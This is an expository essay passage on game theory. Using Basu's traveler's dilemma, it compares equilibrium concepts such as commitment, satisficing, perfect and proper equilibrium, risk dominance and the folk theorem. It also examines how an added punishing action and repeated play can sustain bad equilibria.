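This also works when *p* is large. At *p* = 80, let the mediator recommend either 100 to both or 2 to both, with equal probability. Obeying earns $51 on average. If Lucy refuses, her best claim is 99, which earns her $179 or costs her $78. That averages $50.50, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

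### Committing first

Lucy can do nearly as well without a mediator if she can commit to a claim before Pete writes his. Suppose *p* = 2 and she publicly and irrevocably claims 100. Pete's best reply is 99, so he gets $101 and she gets $97.

If Lucy commits to a claim and Pete sees it before writing his own, she can raise his claim by raising hers, which she can't do when both write at once. If she commits to 2, he writes 2, and if she commits to 100, he writes 99. This only works if she can't revise her claim. Otherwise she would answer his 99 with 98, he would foresee this, and they would go back to undercutting each other.

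Having fewer options can therefore earn Lucy more money. If the rules let her write only 100 but didn't restrict Pete, she would earn $97 in equilibrium, even if both wrote their claims at the same time. If the rules also let her write 99, Pete would write 98 and she would earn $96. Each further claim she was allowed, down to 3, would cost her another dollar. Leonardos and Melolidakis consider it a drawback of Nash equilibrium that extra options can hurt the player who has them.

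Lucy does better still by committing to a mixture, so that Pete knows the probabilities but not the number. They calculate that her best mixture at *p* = 2 is 97, 99 and 100 with equal probability. Pete's replies then earn the following averages:

| Pete's reply | Pete's average | Lucy's average |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | $98.00 | $94.00 |
| 97 | $98.33 | $95.67 |
| 98 | $98.33 | $97.00 |
| 99 | $98.33 | $98.33 |
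| 100 | $97.33 | $100.00 |

Three replies are equally good for Pete, and Lucy wants him to choose 99. She can ensure this at almost no cost by making 100 very slightly more likely than the other two numbers. Each then earns about $98.33, so they have no reason to fight over who goes first.

She sometimes claims 100 in this mixture, although a mixture of lower claims strictly dominates that claim. Dominance compares her claims with Pete's claim held fixed, but she commits to the mixture in order to change what Pete claims.

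At *p* = 80, committing to 100 earns Lucy only $19, while Pete gets $179 by replying with 99. If she commits instead to a coin toss between 100 and 2, his best reply is still 99, and both earn $50.50 on average. Weighting the coin slightly towards 2 would earn her a little more and him less.

Leonardos and Melolidakis want to treat these results as a solution to the original game, not only to a game with different rules. That is hard to accept, because Basu's travelers write at the same time and neither can see the other's probabilities. The leader's mixture resembles many of the game theorists' entries, but those entrants could not commit to anything their opponents could see.

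### Replies that are good enough

*Satisficing Equilibrium*, by Bary Pradelski and Bassel Tarbush, relaxes Nash equilibrium in another way, by requiring each player only to choose one of the *k* best replies to what the other does. With *k* = 1 this is a Nash equilibrium in single claims, while *k* = 2 also allows a second-best reply.

At *p* = 2, every tie is then an equilibrium. If Pete claims 100, Lucy gets $101 by claiming 99 and $100 by matching him, and no other claim pays more than $100, so matching is a second-best reply. The remaining equilibria pair a claim of 2 with a claim of 3 or 4. In the original range, 103 of the 9,801 pairs are equilibria. Pradelski and Tarbush say that people's high claims are consistent with this, but accept that a further theory would have to explain why people choose the high ties.

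They examine only *p* = 2, but we can work out the effect of a larger *p*. When both players make the same claim, well above the minimum, either could earn more by switching to any of *p* − 1 lower claims, so matching is the *p*th best reply. At *p* = 80, (100, 100) therefore remains an equilibrium only with *k* = 80. If *k* stays at 2, the only equilibria are (2, 2), (3, 3) and the pairs of 2 with 3 or 4. The concept thus predicts the effect of *p* correctly without assuming any change in how carefully people choose.

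Its weakness is that it ranks replies but ignores how much money each one loses. At *p* = 80, Pete's claim of 4 counts as a second-best reply to 2, because every claim other than 2 is equally bad. That claim leaves him $78 in debt when he could have had $2. It is also unclear how strangers would reach such an equilibrium in a single game. Pradelski and Tarbush justify it by assuming that each player knows what the other will do, which the travelers don't.

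### Claims that stand out

*The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) extends the logit equilibrium by assuming that some actions attract people more than their payoffs justify. In the model, a player treats each of these **focal** actions as if it paid an extra *δ*, then chooses by the usual logit formula.

In one version, an action is focal if its largest regret is no more than the average largest regret across all the player's actions. With claims from 180 to 300, the focal claims are 240 to 300 at *p* = 5 but only 180 and 181 at *p* = 180. The same calculation for Basu's range gives 51 to 100 at *p* = 2 but only 2 and 3 at *p* = 80.

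In between, high claims stay focal as *p* rises and lower ones become focal too, until at *p* = 48 every claim except 2 and 3 is focal. At *p* = 50, only 2 and 3 are focal. People's claims fall much more steadily than this as *p* rises.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid admit that their sets can be implausibly large, and suggest requiring a claim's largest regret to be below some fraction of the average. A fraction of 0.35 would narrow the set to claims from 279 to 300 in one of Goeree and Holt's two treatments, and to 180 alone in the other. But this adds another number to choose, and with a fraction of 0.2 no claim would be focal at *p* = 180.

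The model has done well in the matching pennies game with the raised payoff, where 96 percent of first players chose *a*. The ordinary logit equilibrium, fitted to this version and a second one together, predicts 79 percent. Adding *δ*, with the same value for both versions, raises the prediction to 95 percent.

However, like the ordinary logit equilibrium, it can't explain why most people claim exactly 300 at *p* = 5. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if an action is focal under their regret rule, so is any action that weakly dominates it. Since 299 weakly dominates 300, it gets the extra *δ* whenever 300 does.

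### Forecasting as a team

Capraro (2013), in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, supposes that people first imagine how a game would go if they acted as a team. They compare this with how it would go if everyone acted alone, and follow the more optimistic forecast. For the traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 100, the forecast has four steps:

1. Alone, both travelers claim 2 and get $2. As a team, they claim 100.
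2. Pete's incentive to leave the team is *p* − 1, the gain from writing 99. His risk is *p* + 2, because Lucy may have gone down to 98, which would leave him with 98 − *p* instead of 100.
3. Lucy takes the probability that he leaves to be his incentive divided by the sum of his incentive and his risk, or (*p* − 1)/(2*p* + 1).
4. If he leaves, she allows for the lowest claim that makes him no worse off, 100 − *p*. She would then get 100 − 2*p*.

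At *p* = 2, she gives Pete a one in five chance of leaving, which would reduce her payment to $96. Her forecast for the team is therefore $99.20, far above $2. Capraro then restricts the travelers to strategies that give both of them at least this much on average, and the equilibrium under that restriction is a mixture of 99 and 100. At *p* = 80, the forecast is about $21.50, and the travelers claim 21 or 22.

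*A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation* (2013) sketches the same steps for Goeree and Holt's range at *p* = 5, where the model predicts claims of 296 and 297. Goeree and Holt's players averaged 280. At *p* = 180, the team forecast is below the lowest allowed claim, so the model predicts 180, which is what most players claimed.

Over most of the range, the predicted claim falls by about one unit for each unit added to *p*. With claims from 80 to 200, it is about 196 at *p* = 5, 152 at *p* = 50 and 121 at *p* = 80. The Virginia students' first claims at these values averaged roughly 180, 130 and 120. At the two larger values of *p*, the model fits these first claims better than the students' last claims, as expected of a theory about people who play once.

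*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), which extends the model to larger groups, calls it parameter-free. No number has to be estimated from the data, but Capraro chose the formula for the probability because it seemed natural, and he says there are many other ways to compare incentive and risk. The prediction also depends heavily on the limit on strategies. Lucy would still gain by undercutting, but the model rules out any strategy that would push Pete below the forecast.

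### A measure of the temptation

The selfishness level measures how much concern for joint earnings the travelers would need to stay at 100. It equals (*p* − 1)/2 and does not predict what they will claim. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, by Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer, also shows how to convert this concern into a way of dividing the money the players already receive.

Suppose each traveler must give the other a fraction *s* of any payment. The lower claimant then gets the lower claim plus *p*(1 − 2*s*), and the higher claimant gets the lower claim minus the same amount. Sharing therefore has the same effect as reducing *p*. The tie at 100 becomes an equilibrium once *p*(1 − 2*s*) falls to 1, which requires *s* = (*p* − 1)/(2*p*). The travelers need to share a quarter of what they get at *p* = 2, and just over 49 percent at *p* = 80.

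Computer scientists more often use the price of anarchy, the most that players could earn together divided by what they earn together in their worst equilibrium. For the travelers this is 200/4 = 50 at every *p* above 1, so it is the same for a small penalty and a ruinous one. It would also drop to about 2 if the airline gave each traveler an extra $98 whatever they wrote, which would change neither their incentives nor the selfishness level.

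### The predictions side by side

The table applies each concept to claims from 2 to 100. The entries for optimin assume single claims, and those for satisficing equilibrium assume *k* = 2. Capraro's model is the only one here that gives an almost exact claim and lowers it gradually as *p* rises.

| Concept | *p* = 2 | *p* = 80 | Responds to *p*? | How precise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | No | One claim |
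| Optimin | Both claim 100 | Both claim 2, or one claims 99 and the other 100 | Yes | One pair at *p* = 2, three at *p* = 80 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 2 | 2 | No | One claim |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Many, such as a coin toss between (100, 100) and (98, 98) | Many, such as a coin toss between (100, 100) and (2, 2) | Yes | A range |
| Commitment by one traveler | Leader mixes 97, 99 and 100; follower claims 99 | A coin toss between 2 and 100 makes the follower claim 99 | Yes | A mixture and a reply to it |
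| Satisficing equilibrium | Every tie, and 2 with 3 or 4 | (2, 2), (3, 3), and 2 with 3 or 4 | Yes | A range |
| Regret-based focal set | 51 to 100 | 2 and 3 | Yes | A range |
| Capraro's model | 99 or 100 | 21 or 22 | Yes | Two neighbouring claims |
| Selfishness level | 0.5 | 39.5 | Yes | No claim |

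## Adding a punishing action to the one-shot game

In Basu's original game, Lucy's worst possible outcome is getting nothing. In the following game, made up for illustration, the travelers can make each other lose money. Suppose the manager adds a box marked "punish" to the claim form. A traveler who ticks it makes no claim. If Lucy ticks the box and Pete makes a claim, she pays $1 and he pays $10, whatever he claimed. If both tick it, each pays $5. The other rules stay the same, with claims from 2 to 100 and *p* = 2.

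Each traveler now has 100 possible actions. These are Lucy's payoffs in dollars for some of them:

| Lucy's action ↓ / Pete's action → | 2 | 3 | 99 | 100 | punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 101 | −10 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 97 | 100 | −10 |
| punish | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |

Lucy and Pete fill in their forms at the same time, so despite its name, the box doesn't let her punish him for undercutting her. She could threaten to do that only if they played further rounds.

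### A second strict equilibrium

If Pete makes a claim, punishing is Lucy's worst option, because it costs her a dollar while any claim earns her at least zero. But if Pete punishes, she loses $10 by making any claim and only $5 by punishing. Punishing is therefore the only best response to punishing, so mutual punishment is a strict equilibrium.

The old equilibrium, (2, 2), remains and is also strict, because if Pete claims 2, Lucy gets $2 by matching him and loses $1 by punishing him. In a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, each traveler punishes with probability 3/8 and otherwise claims 2, and each loses $2.50 on average. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic equilibrium* that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, and that those with two equilibria in single actions almost always have at least one more in mixed strategies.

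Both travelers would prefer any of the original game's 9,801 outcomes to the new equilibrium of mutual punishment. This includes outcomes with unequal claims, because the higher claimant still gets at least zero.

Rationalisability now leaves two actions, claiming 2 and punishing. Being punished costs Lucy the same $10 whatever she claims, so the possibility of it doesn't affect which claim is best. If she thinks Pete might make a claim, she compares her claims just as before, and the same rounds of removal eliminate 100, then 99, and so on down to 3. If she is certain that he will punish, her best response is to punish too, so punishing survives every round.

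Common knowledge of rationality therefore no longer determines a single action for each traveler. Both may claim 2, both may punish, or Lucy may claim 2 because she expects Pete to claim 2, while Pete punishes because he expects her to punish.

### Small mistakes

The original game has only one Nash equilibrium, so refinements of Nash equilibrium were no help there. The game with the punishing action has three, and one might expect the refinements to rule out mutual punishment.

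Reinhard Selten proposed two of the best-known refinements. His subgame-perfect equilibrium, from 1965, rules out threats that a player would not carry out. It makes no difference here because the travelers each move once, at the same time. In his **perfect equilibrium**, from 1975, players have "trembling hands" and occasionally choose an action they didn't intend. An equilibrium is perfect if each player's strategy is still a best response when the other makes every possible mistake with some tiny probability. This needs to hold for only one pattern of mistakes, but it must continue to hold as the mistakes become rarer.

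Roger Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978) defines **proper equilibrium**, in which players are far less likely to make a mistake that lowers their payoff a lot than one that lowers it a little. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

According to Weibull's *Lecture 4* (2015), every strict equilibrium passes both tests, so mutual punishment does too. If an action is better than every other by a definite amount, it remains the best when mistakes are rare enough, whatever those mistakes are. Suppose Pete means to punish but sometimes claims 100 by mistake, the mistake that most rewards Lucy for making a claim. When he does, she earns $101 if she claims 99. But claiming loses her an extra $5 whenever he punishes as intended, so she should punish unless he makes this mistake more than 5/107 of the time, about 4.7 percent.

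The equilibrium at 2 is easier to upset than the worse equilibrium. As in the original game, Lucy does better by claiming 99 if there is even slightly more than a 2 percent chance that Pete will claim 100. By this measure, the worse equilibrium is more than twice as robust.

Mutual punishment is also insensitive to small errors in the payoffs. If the travelers had misjudged each payoff by a dollar or two, punishing would still be the best response to punishing. Such tests show whether a small disturbance would give a player a reason to leave an equilibrium, not how much the players lose by being there.

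### Caution and risk dominance

The maximin choice is to punish, because Lucy can lose at most $5 by punishing but could lose $10 with any claim. Before the manager added the box, she could guarantee herself $2 by claiming 2. Now the best she can guarantee is a loss of $5.

Apt shows in *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* that no equilibrium pays a player less than the most that player could guarantee alone. Mutual punishment pays exactly this amount, as (2, 2) did in the original game, so neither game can have a worse equilibrium. Adding the punishing action lowers the worst possible equilibrium payoff by $7, even though neither traveler has to use it.

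**Risk dominance**, which John Harsanyi and Selten developed, compares two equilibria by how much each player would lose if only that player switched away. At (2, 2), a traveler who switches to punishing loses $3, going from getting $2 to paying $1. At mutual punishment, a traveler who switches to a claim of 2 loses another $5. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates the other. The products are 3 × 3 = 9 for (2, 2) and 5 × 5 = 25 for mutual punishment, so mutual punishment risk-dominates (2, 2).

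If Lucy thinks Pete is equally likely to claim 2 or punish, she loses $4 on average by claiming 2 and $3 by punishing. She should punish whenever she thinks the chance that he will punish is more than 3/8.

Hans Carlsson and van Damme gave a further argument for risk dominance in 1993. They assumed that players observe the payoffs with a small error. To apply their argument here, suppose the travelers can only claim 2 or punish, and the airline pays anyone who ticks the box an extra *y* dollars, which may be negative. Each traveler observes *y* with a small error.

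1. If *y* is above 3, punishing is better whatever the other traveler does.
2. If Lucy sees a *y* just below 3, she thinks there is about an even chance that Pete has seen a higher number than she has. There is therefore a good chance that he will punish, so she should punish too.
3. Pete can work this out, so he should punish at slightly lower values of *y* as well, and so on downwards.
4. The chain stops at *y* = −1, where an even chance of being punished makes the two actions equally good.

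A similar chain starts below −5, where claiming 2 is always better, and works upwards to the same point. In the original illustration *y* is zero, so both travelers should punish, even if each is almost sure of the payoffs and knows that (2, 2) would be better for both.

Risk dominance doesn't depend on how bad an equilibrium is. Harsanyi and Selten justified it with a set of axioms, which van Damme sets out. One is that the comparison should depend only on which action is best against each belief. Suppose we subtract another $1,000 from each traveler's payoff whenever the other punishes, whatever the first traveler does. Each now loses $1,005 at mutual punishment, but would lose $1,010 by making a claim instead. The gap is still $5, so mutual punishment still risk-dominates (2, 2).

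The comparison also leaves out the claims people usually make, because Harsanyi and Selten's method first discards any action that is never a best response when the players are unsure which of the two equilibria applies. This removes every claim from 3 to 100. But if Lucy thinks Pete is equally likely to punish or to claim 100, she expects to earn $45.50 by claiming 99 and to lose $3 by punishing. Punishing looks safer only when the alternative is an equilibrium in which she earns almost nothing.

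### Comparing what the players get

The simplest objection to mutual punishment is that both travelers would be better off at (2, 2). Harsanyi and Selten call this payoff dominance and give it priority when it conflicts with risk dominance, so under their theory the solution would be (2, 2). Van Damme doesn't find their arguments for that priority fully convincing, since they require each player to rely on the other's concern for what is good for both.

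If we reject mutual punishment because another pair of actions would pay both players more, we must also reject (2, 2), because both would prefer (100, 100). A defender of standard game theory can reply that mutual punishment is different because the travelers could move to a better equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing alone. They can't do this from (2, 2), since each would want to undercut any higher tie.

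Ismail's optimin criterion still selects (100, 100) without using this distinction. It counts only profitable ways of breaking an agreement. If the travelers agree to claim 100, Pete would get $100 by keeping the agreement but lose $1 by punishing Lucy, so the agreement still guarantees her $97. Mutual punishment guarantees each of them a loss of $5, so the criterion does not select it.

Optimin would give the same answer if being punished cost a traveler a million dollars. This is sensible if the travelers trust each other to pursue their own interests. But if Pete fears that Lucy will punish him, he has a selfish reason to punish her, and the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

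### How large the punishment is

Iterated regret minimisation also rules out punishing at first. If Lucy punishes and Pete claims 100, she loses $1 when she could have earned $101, a regret of $102. The box adds only one new source of regret for her claims. If Pete punishes her, she loses $10 when she could have lost $5. The largest regret of a claim *c*, in dollars, is therefore the larger of 5 and 99 − *c*.

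| Round | Actions left | Their largest regret in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 to 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 96 to 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 97 | 2 |

The first round removes punish and 2, which eliminates all three equilibria. In the second, punishment is no longer possible, and 94 and 95 drop out because their regrets against a claim of 100 are 5 and 4. The last round is the same as in the original game. Adding the punishing action makes the procedure one round longer but doesn't change its result.

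Suppose that a traveler who makes a claim and is punished loses $200 instead of $10. Every claim then has a largest regret of 195, because Lucy would lose $200 if punished when she could have lost only $5 by punishing too. The largest regret of punishing is still 102. Both travelers therefore punish, and each loses $5.

The outcome changes when the loss imposed on a punished claimant is $107. If the loss is $106, both travelers claim 97 and receive $97. If it is $108, both punish. The $2 increase leaves each traveler $102 worse off, although neither pays this penalty in either outcome.

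This happens because, under Halpern and Pass's rule, Lucy takes seriously the possibility that Pete will punish, even if she can think of no reason why he would. She fears missing $101 more than she fears a small punishment, but not more than she fears a large one, however unlikely the large one may be.

Mutual punishment qualifies as a solution at very different levels of severity, depending on the concept used. This comparison varies only the loss to a punished claimant. A traveler who punishes alone still loses $1, and each traveler loses $5 if both punish.

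| Concept | Loss to a punished claimant above which it accepts or selects punish |
|---|---|
| Rationalisability | Accepts it at $5 or more |
| Perfect and proper equilibrium | $5 |
| Maximin | $5 |
| Risk dominance over (2, 2) | $8 |
| Iterated regret minimisation | $107 |
| Payoff dominance | Never |
| Optimin | Never |

Regret minimisation is not always a better form of caution than maximin. Apt gives a game in which two players who follow maximin get 100 each, while two who minimise their largest regret get 97 and 1. Both rules depend only on worst cases, so either can do badly if the other player has no reason to bring about its worst case.

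### When punishing is no protection

The refinements do reject mutual punishment if punishing back offers no protection, for example if the original payoffs are changed so that each traveler loses $10 when both punish. If Pete punishes, Lucy then loses $10 whatever she does. If he makes a claim, she does better with any claim than by punishing. Every claim therefore weakly dominates punishing.

Mutual punishment is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither traveler can gain by changing alone. But it is no longer strict, and it is not perfect, because the slightest chance that Pete will make a claim by mistake gives Lucy a reason to make one too. Van Damme notes that in two-player games, the perfect equilibria are exactly those in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

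The punishing action has the opposite effect on rationalisability. If Lucy is certain that Pete will punish, all of her actions are equally good, so even a claim of 100 is a best response. Punishing is also a best response to itself, so it is never eliminated, and Lucy can always believe that Pete will punish. All 100 actions are therefore rationalisable, and the reasoning that led from 100 down to 2 no longer works, even though no cautious player would punish.

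Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, favour a procedure that avoids this. It first removes all weakly dominated actions in one round, then repeatedly removes only strictly dominated ones. Here the first round removes 100 and punish, and the later rounds remove everything else except 2. Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg derived this procedure by assuming a little uncertainty about the payoffs, and Tilman Börgers derived it by assuming that rationality is almost common knowledge.

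These results depend on an exact tie. If mutual punishment cost each traveler $9.99 instead of $10, it would again be a strict equilibrium, and so perfect and proper. Lucy would have a reason to punish only if Pete claimed 100 by mistake less than about once in 10,000 times, but that is enough, because the definition lets mistakes become as rare as we like. Risk dominance gives a more sensible result here. It favors (2, 2) by a wide margin, because a traveler loses $3 by leaving (2, 2) and only one cent by leaving mutual punishment.

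### Myerson's game

Adding a harmful action can also protect a poor equilibrium in which nobody uses that action. Myerson published an example in 1978, which Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, works through. Call the actions A, B and C. Both players always receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest at all:

| First player ↓ / Second player → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
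| A | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| C | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without C, each player gets 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to A alone still gets nothing. But A weakly dominates B, so this equilibrium isn't perfect. If there is any chance that the other player will choose A by mistake, A is the better choice.

Adding action C gives each player a way to make both lose at least 7. C is never better than B, and it is worse unless the other player also chooses C. Yet adding it makes the equilibrium at B perfect. Suppose each player means to choose B but mistakenly chooses A 1 percent of the time and C 1 percent of the time. A player who chooses A then averages 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and one who chooses B averages −0.07. B is the best response because a player who chooses it loses 7 rather than 9 when the other mistakenly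 chooses C. The same holds if each mistake happens once in a million times.

The argument requires players to choose C by mistake at least half as often as they choose A by mistake. Myerson thought this was unreasonable. When the other player chooses B, choosing C by mistake lowers a player's payoff by 7, while choosing A lowers it by almost nothing, so people should take much more care to avoid C. If mistaken choices of C are far rarer than mistaken choices of A, choosing A is better, and the equilibrium at B is not proper.

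The game therefore has three equilibria in single actions, and each concept accepts a different number of them:

| Equilibrium | Payoff to each | Nash | Perfect | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both choose B | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both choose C | −7 | Yes | No | No |

The equilibrium at C resembles mutual punishment in the version where punishing back offers no protection, and it fails for the same reason. In the equilibrium at B, by contrast, the players never use the harmful action and only guard against it.

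C is only weakly dominated, but a strictly dominated action can have the same effect. Weibull gives the example of a firm that threatens to fight a rival that enters its market. If the rival stays out, the firm gets 3 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, each gets 0 if the firm fights and 2 if it yields. An equilibrium in which the rival stays out because the firm would fight is not perfect, since yielding is better for the firm if the rival enters by mistake.

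Weibull then gives the rival a "dumb" third action that is always worse than staying out. The firm gets 2 if it fights this action and 1 if it yields. If the rival is three times as likely to take this action by mistake as to enter by mistake, the firm does better by fighting. The threat to fight is then part of a perfect equilibrium. That equilibrium still isn't proper, because a rival that expects a fight loses 3 by taking the dumb action and only 1 by entering, so the dumb action should be the rarer mistake.

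But properness can't rank mistakes that lower a player's payoff by the same amount. In an example from Hillas and Kohlberg, the first player has one good action, which gives that player 2 if the second player chooses Left and 1 if the second player chooses Right. The first player also has two bad actions, which always give that player 0. The second player gets 1 by choosing Left against the first bad action or Right against the second, and otherwise gets 0.

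The first player will surely take the good action, so the second player's choice seems to make no difference to the second player. But the first player's payoff depends on which of the two bad actions we remove first, even though no sensible player would take either. If we start by removing the second bad action, Left weakly dominates Right, and the first player gets 2. If we start by removing the first, Right weakly dominates Left, and the first player gets 1.

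### What is unreasonable about mutual punishment?

Myerson's refinement doesn't rule out the equilibrium in the original illustration, because punishing is the best response to being punished and so isn't dominated. If the equilibrium is unreasonable, the problem must be the belief that supports it.

Lucy punishes because she expects Pete to, and Pete punishes because he expects her to. One complaint is that this reasoning is circular, but many sensible customs are circular in the same way. People in Britain, for example, drive on the left because they expect everyone else to.

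A better objection is that nothing would lead the travelers to expect punishment. Punishing is the worst response to every claim. If Lucy starts with any definite claim Pete might make and works out her best response, then his best response to that, and so on, the claims will fall one dollar at a time until they reach 2 and stay there, so she will never arrive at punishing.

Level-k reasoning gives the same answer. If a level-0 player picks at random from all 100 actions, a level-1 player claims 96 or 97, because those claims earn about $48 on average and punishing loses about a dollar. Higher levels claim a little less, and none of them punishes. The equilibrium at 2 is also a poor prediction for strangers when *p* is small, but at least a series of profitable steps leads to it.

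How afraid Lucy must be before she should punish depends on what she thinks Pete will do otherwise:

| Pete's claim if he doesn't punish | Lucy's best claim | Chance of his punishing above which she should punish |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 95.3% |
| 50 | 49 | 91.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 70.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 37.5% |

Travelers who expect high claims would punish only if they were almost certain of being punished themselves, while those who expect a claim of 2 have much less to lose and would punish at a much lower risk of being punished. If travelers ever did come to punish each other, it would probably be after competition had already lowered their claims to 2.

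### Persisting and getting there

Defenders of Nash equilibrium can reply that it was never meant to explain how players reach an equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg describe it as a test of whether "some established way in which the game will be played" would defeat itself. Suppose everyone who flies with this airline ticks the box. The custom is terrible for everyone, but a new traveler who knows about it should tick the box too, since making any claim would cost another $5.

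This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't make mutual punishment a plausible prediction for Lucy and Pete, who have no established way of playing. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss several accounts of how players might come to have one, and these support mutual punishment to different degrees.

In one story, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, game theorists advise the players, and all give the same advice. Each traveler would have reason to follow that advice whether it was to punish or to claim 2, but advisers who wanted to help their clients would all recommend claiming 2.

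In another, the players know only the rules, and since they have the same information, they form the same expectations. This would rule out Lucy expecting 2 while Pete expects punishment. But they still wouldn't know which of the two to expect, and they would have no reason to settle on the one that is worse for both.

The travelers might also talk before they fill in their forms. They would surely agree to claim 2 rather than punish, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement alone. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that such an agreement may still fail to create trust. If Lucy means to claim 2, she wants Pete to make a claim, because she then gets $2 instead of losing $10. If she means to punish, she also wants him to make a claim, because she then loses $1 instead of $5. She would promise to claim 2 in either case, so Pete cannot infer from her promise what she will do.

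Aumann's argument shows that talk may not calm a traveler who is already afraid, but it doesn't explain why either traveler should be afraid to begin with. If Lucy believed the other traveler would keep his word, she would gain nothing by punishing him.

A population of travelers could get stuck in a custom by historical accident, so it matters how hard the custom is to break. Van Damme reports that when players learn or imitate one another and occasionally experiment, the risk-dominant equilibrium may be the only one to survive in the long run, because it takes more experimenters to upset it. If travelers could only claim 2 or punish, the risk-dominant equilibrium would be for everyone to punish. In a population that claims 2, punishing would pay better once more than 3/8 had switched to it, whereas more than 5/8 of a punishing population would have to switch before claiming 2 paid better.

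However, the experimenters could claim 100 instead of 2. They would then lose $10 when they meet a punisher but get $100 when they meet one another. Once they made up about 5 percent of a large population, they would earn more on average than the travelers who still punish. Mutual punishment is still a Nash equilibrium, because that only requires that no single traveler can profit by leaving it.

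## Punishment when the game is repeated

If Lucy and Pete fly together repeatedly, each can base their next action on the other's last claim. The threat of such a response can keep both travelers claiming 100 in every round, but it can also keep players in outcomes that everyone hates.

### Keeping claims at 100

Suppose first that Lucy and Pete play the original game, without the box, endlessly at *p* = 2. Each plans to claim 100 as long as both have always claimed 100, and to claim 2 forever once either has claimed anything else.

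If Pete undercuts once, he gets $101 in that round instead of $100, and then $2 in every later round instead of $100. Let *δ* be the weight he gives to a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. It may be below 1 because he is impatient, or because there may not be a next round. Keeping to the plan is worth 100/(1 − *δ*) to him, and undercutting is worth 101 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so he keeps to the plan if *δ* is at least 1/99. A traveler who sees a 2 percent chance of another round should therefore still claim 100.

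For other values of *p*, the weight must be at least (*p* − 1)/(*p* + 97), which is one third at *p* = 50 and about 0.45 at *p* = 80. A larger *p* therefore makes high claims harder to sustain in the repeated game, whereas equilibrium claims in a single game stay at 2 whatever *p* is.

The plan is a **subgame-perfect equilibrium**, meaning that it remains an equilibrium after every history, including those the plan would never produce. The threat is credible because, once someone undercuts, both travelers claim 2 forever and neither can gain by changing their own claims alone.

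This argument does not single out 100, because with the same threat the travelers could claim 57 in every round, or 3 if *δ* is at least one half.

### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, set out its main versions. If players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium with any average payoffs that meet two conditions:

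- **Feasibility.** Some mixture of the one-shot game's outcomes must produce these averages. The travelers can average $50 each, but not $101 each, because the airline never pays them more than $200 in total.
- **Individual rationality.** Each player must average more than their **minmax payoff**. This is the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to if the player knows what they are doing and makes the best response.

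In Basu's game, Pete can hold Lucy to her minmax payoff of $2 by claiming 2. No equilibrium can give her a lower average payoff, because she can always get at least $2 by responding best to Pete's strategy.

In the simplest proof, everyone holds a deviator down to the minmax payoff forever. This gives a Nash equilibrium, but the punishers may suffer too and might prefer to stop. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem for two players by having both minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If either fails to take part, the punishment starts again. They prove that this punishment can support any payoffs that meet the two conditions in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

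The travelers don't need such elaborate punishments. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games* that if a one-shot equilibrium already gives every player their minmax payoff, players can threaten to return to it. Both travelers claiming 2 is such an equilibrium.

### What the punishing action adds

Restoring the punishment box to the form lowers Lucy's minmax payoff from $2 to −$5, her payoff when both travelers punish. It doesn't change the most that the two can earn together.

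This allows equilibria that the original game excluded. For example, the travelers might punish each other in nineteen rounds out of twenty and claim 100 in the twentieth, which earns each an average of 25 cents a round. If either deviates, both punish for ever. For patient travelers this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it is worse for both than claiming 2 every time.

Patient travelers gain nothing from the box in return, since they could already sustain claims of 100 without it. It helps slightly less patient travelers only a little. Threatening to punish for ever, rather than to claim 2 for ever, lowers the weight they must give to the next round from 1/99 to 1/106 at *p* = 2, and from 0.45 to 0.43 at *p* = 80.

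Repetition also brings back some of what the one-shot refinements rule out. They reject mutual punishment if it costs each traveler $10, because punishing back then offers no protection. But the minmax payoff in that version is −$10, so by Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each traveler loses an average of $9 a round.

### A hundred prisoners

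A terrible equilibrium can also arise without a lower minmax payoff. In *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, Jessica Taylor (2023) gives an example in which the players have no conflict of interest. A hundred prisoners sit in cages, each with a dial that goes from 30 to 100. They all experience the same temperature, which is the average of their settings in degrees Celsius. The prisoners can't die, and each extra degree is equally unpleasant for all of them.

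In a single round, every prisoner should choose 30, whatever the others do. But suppose they all follow this rule:

1. The target starts at 99, and everyone sets their dial to the target.
2. If anyone sets a dial below the target, the target for the next round is 100.
3. Otherwise, the target for the next round is 99.

A prisoner who turns a dial down to 30 cools the cages a little now and heats them by more in the next round:

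| Target this round | Temperature if one prisoner chooses 30 | Relief now | Extra heat next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 100 | 99.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

Everyone therefore keeps their dial at 99, and the temperature stays at 99 degrees for ever.

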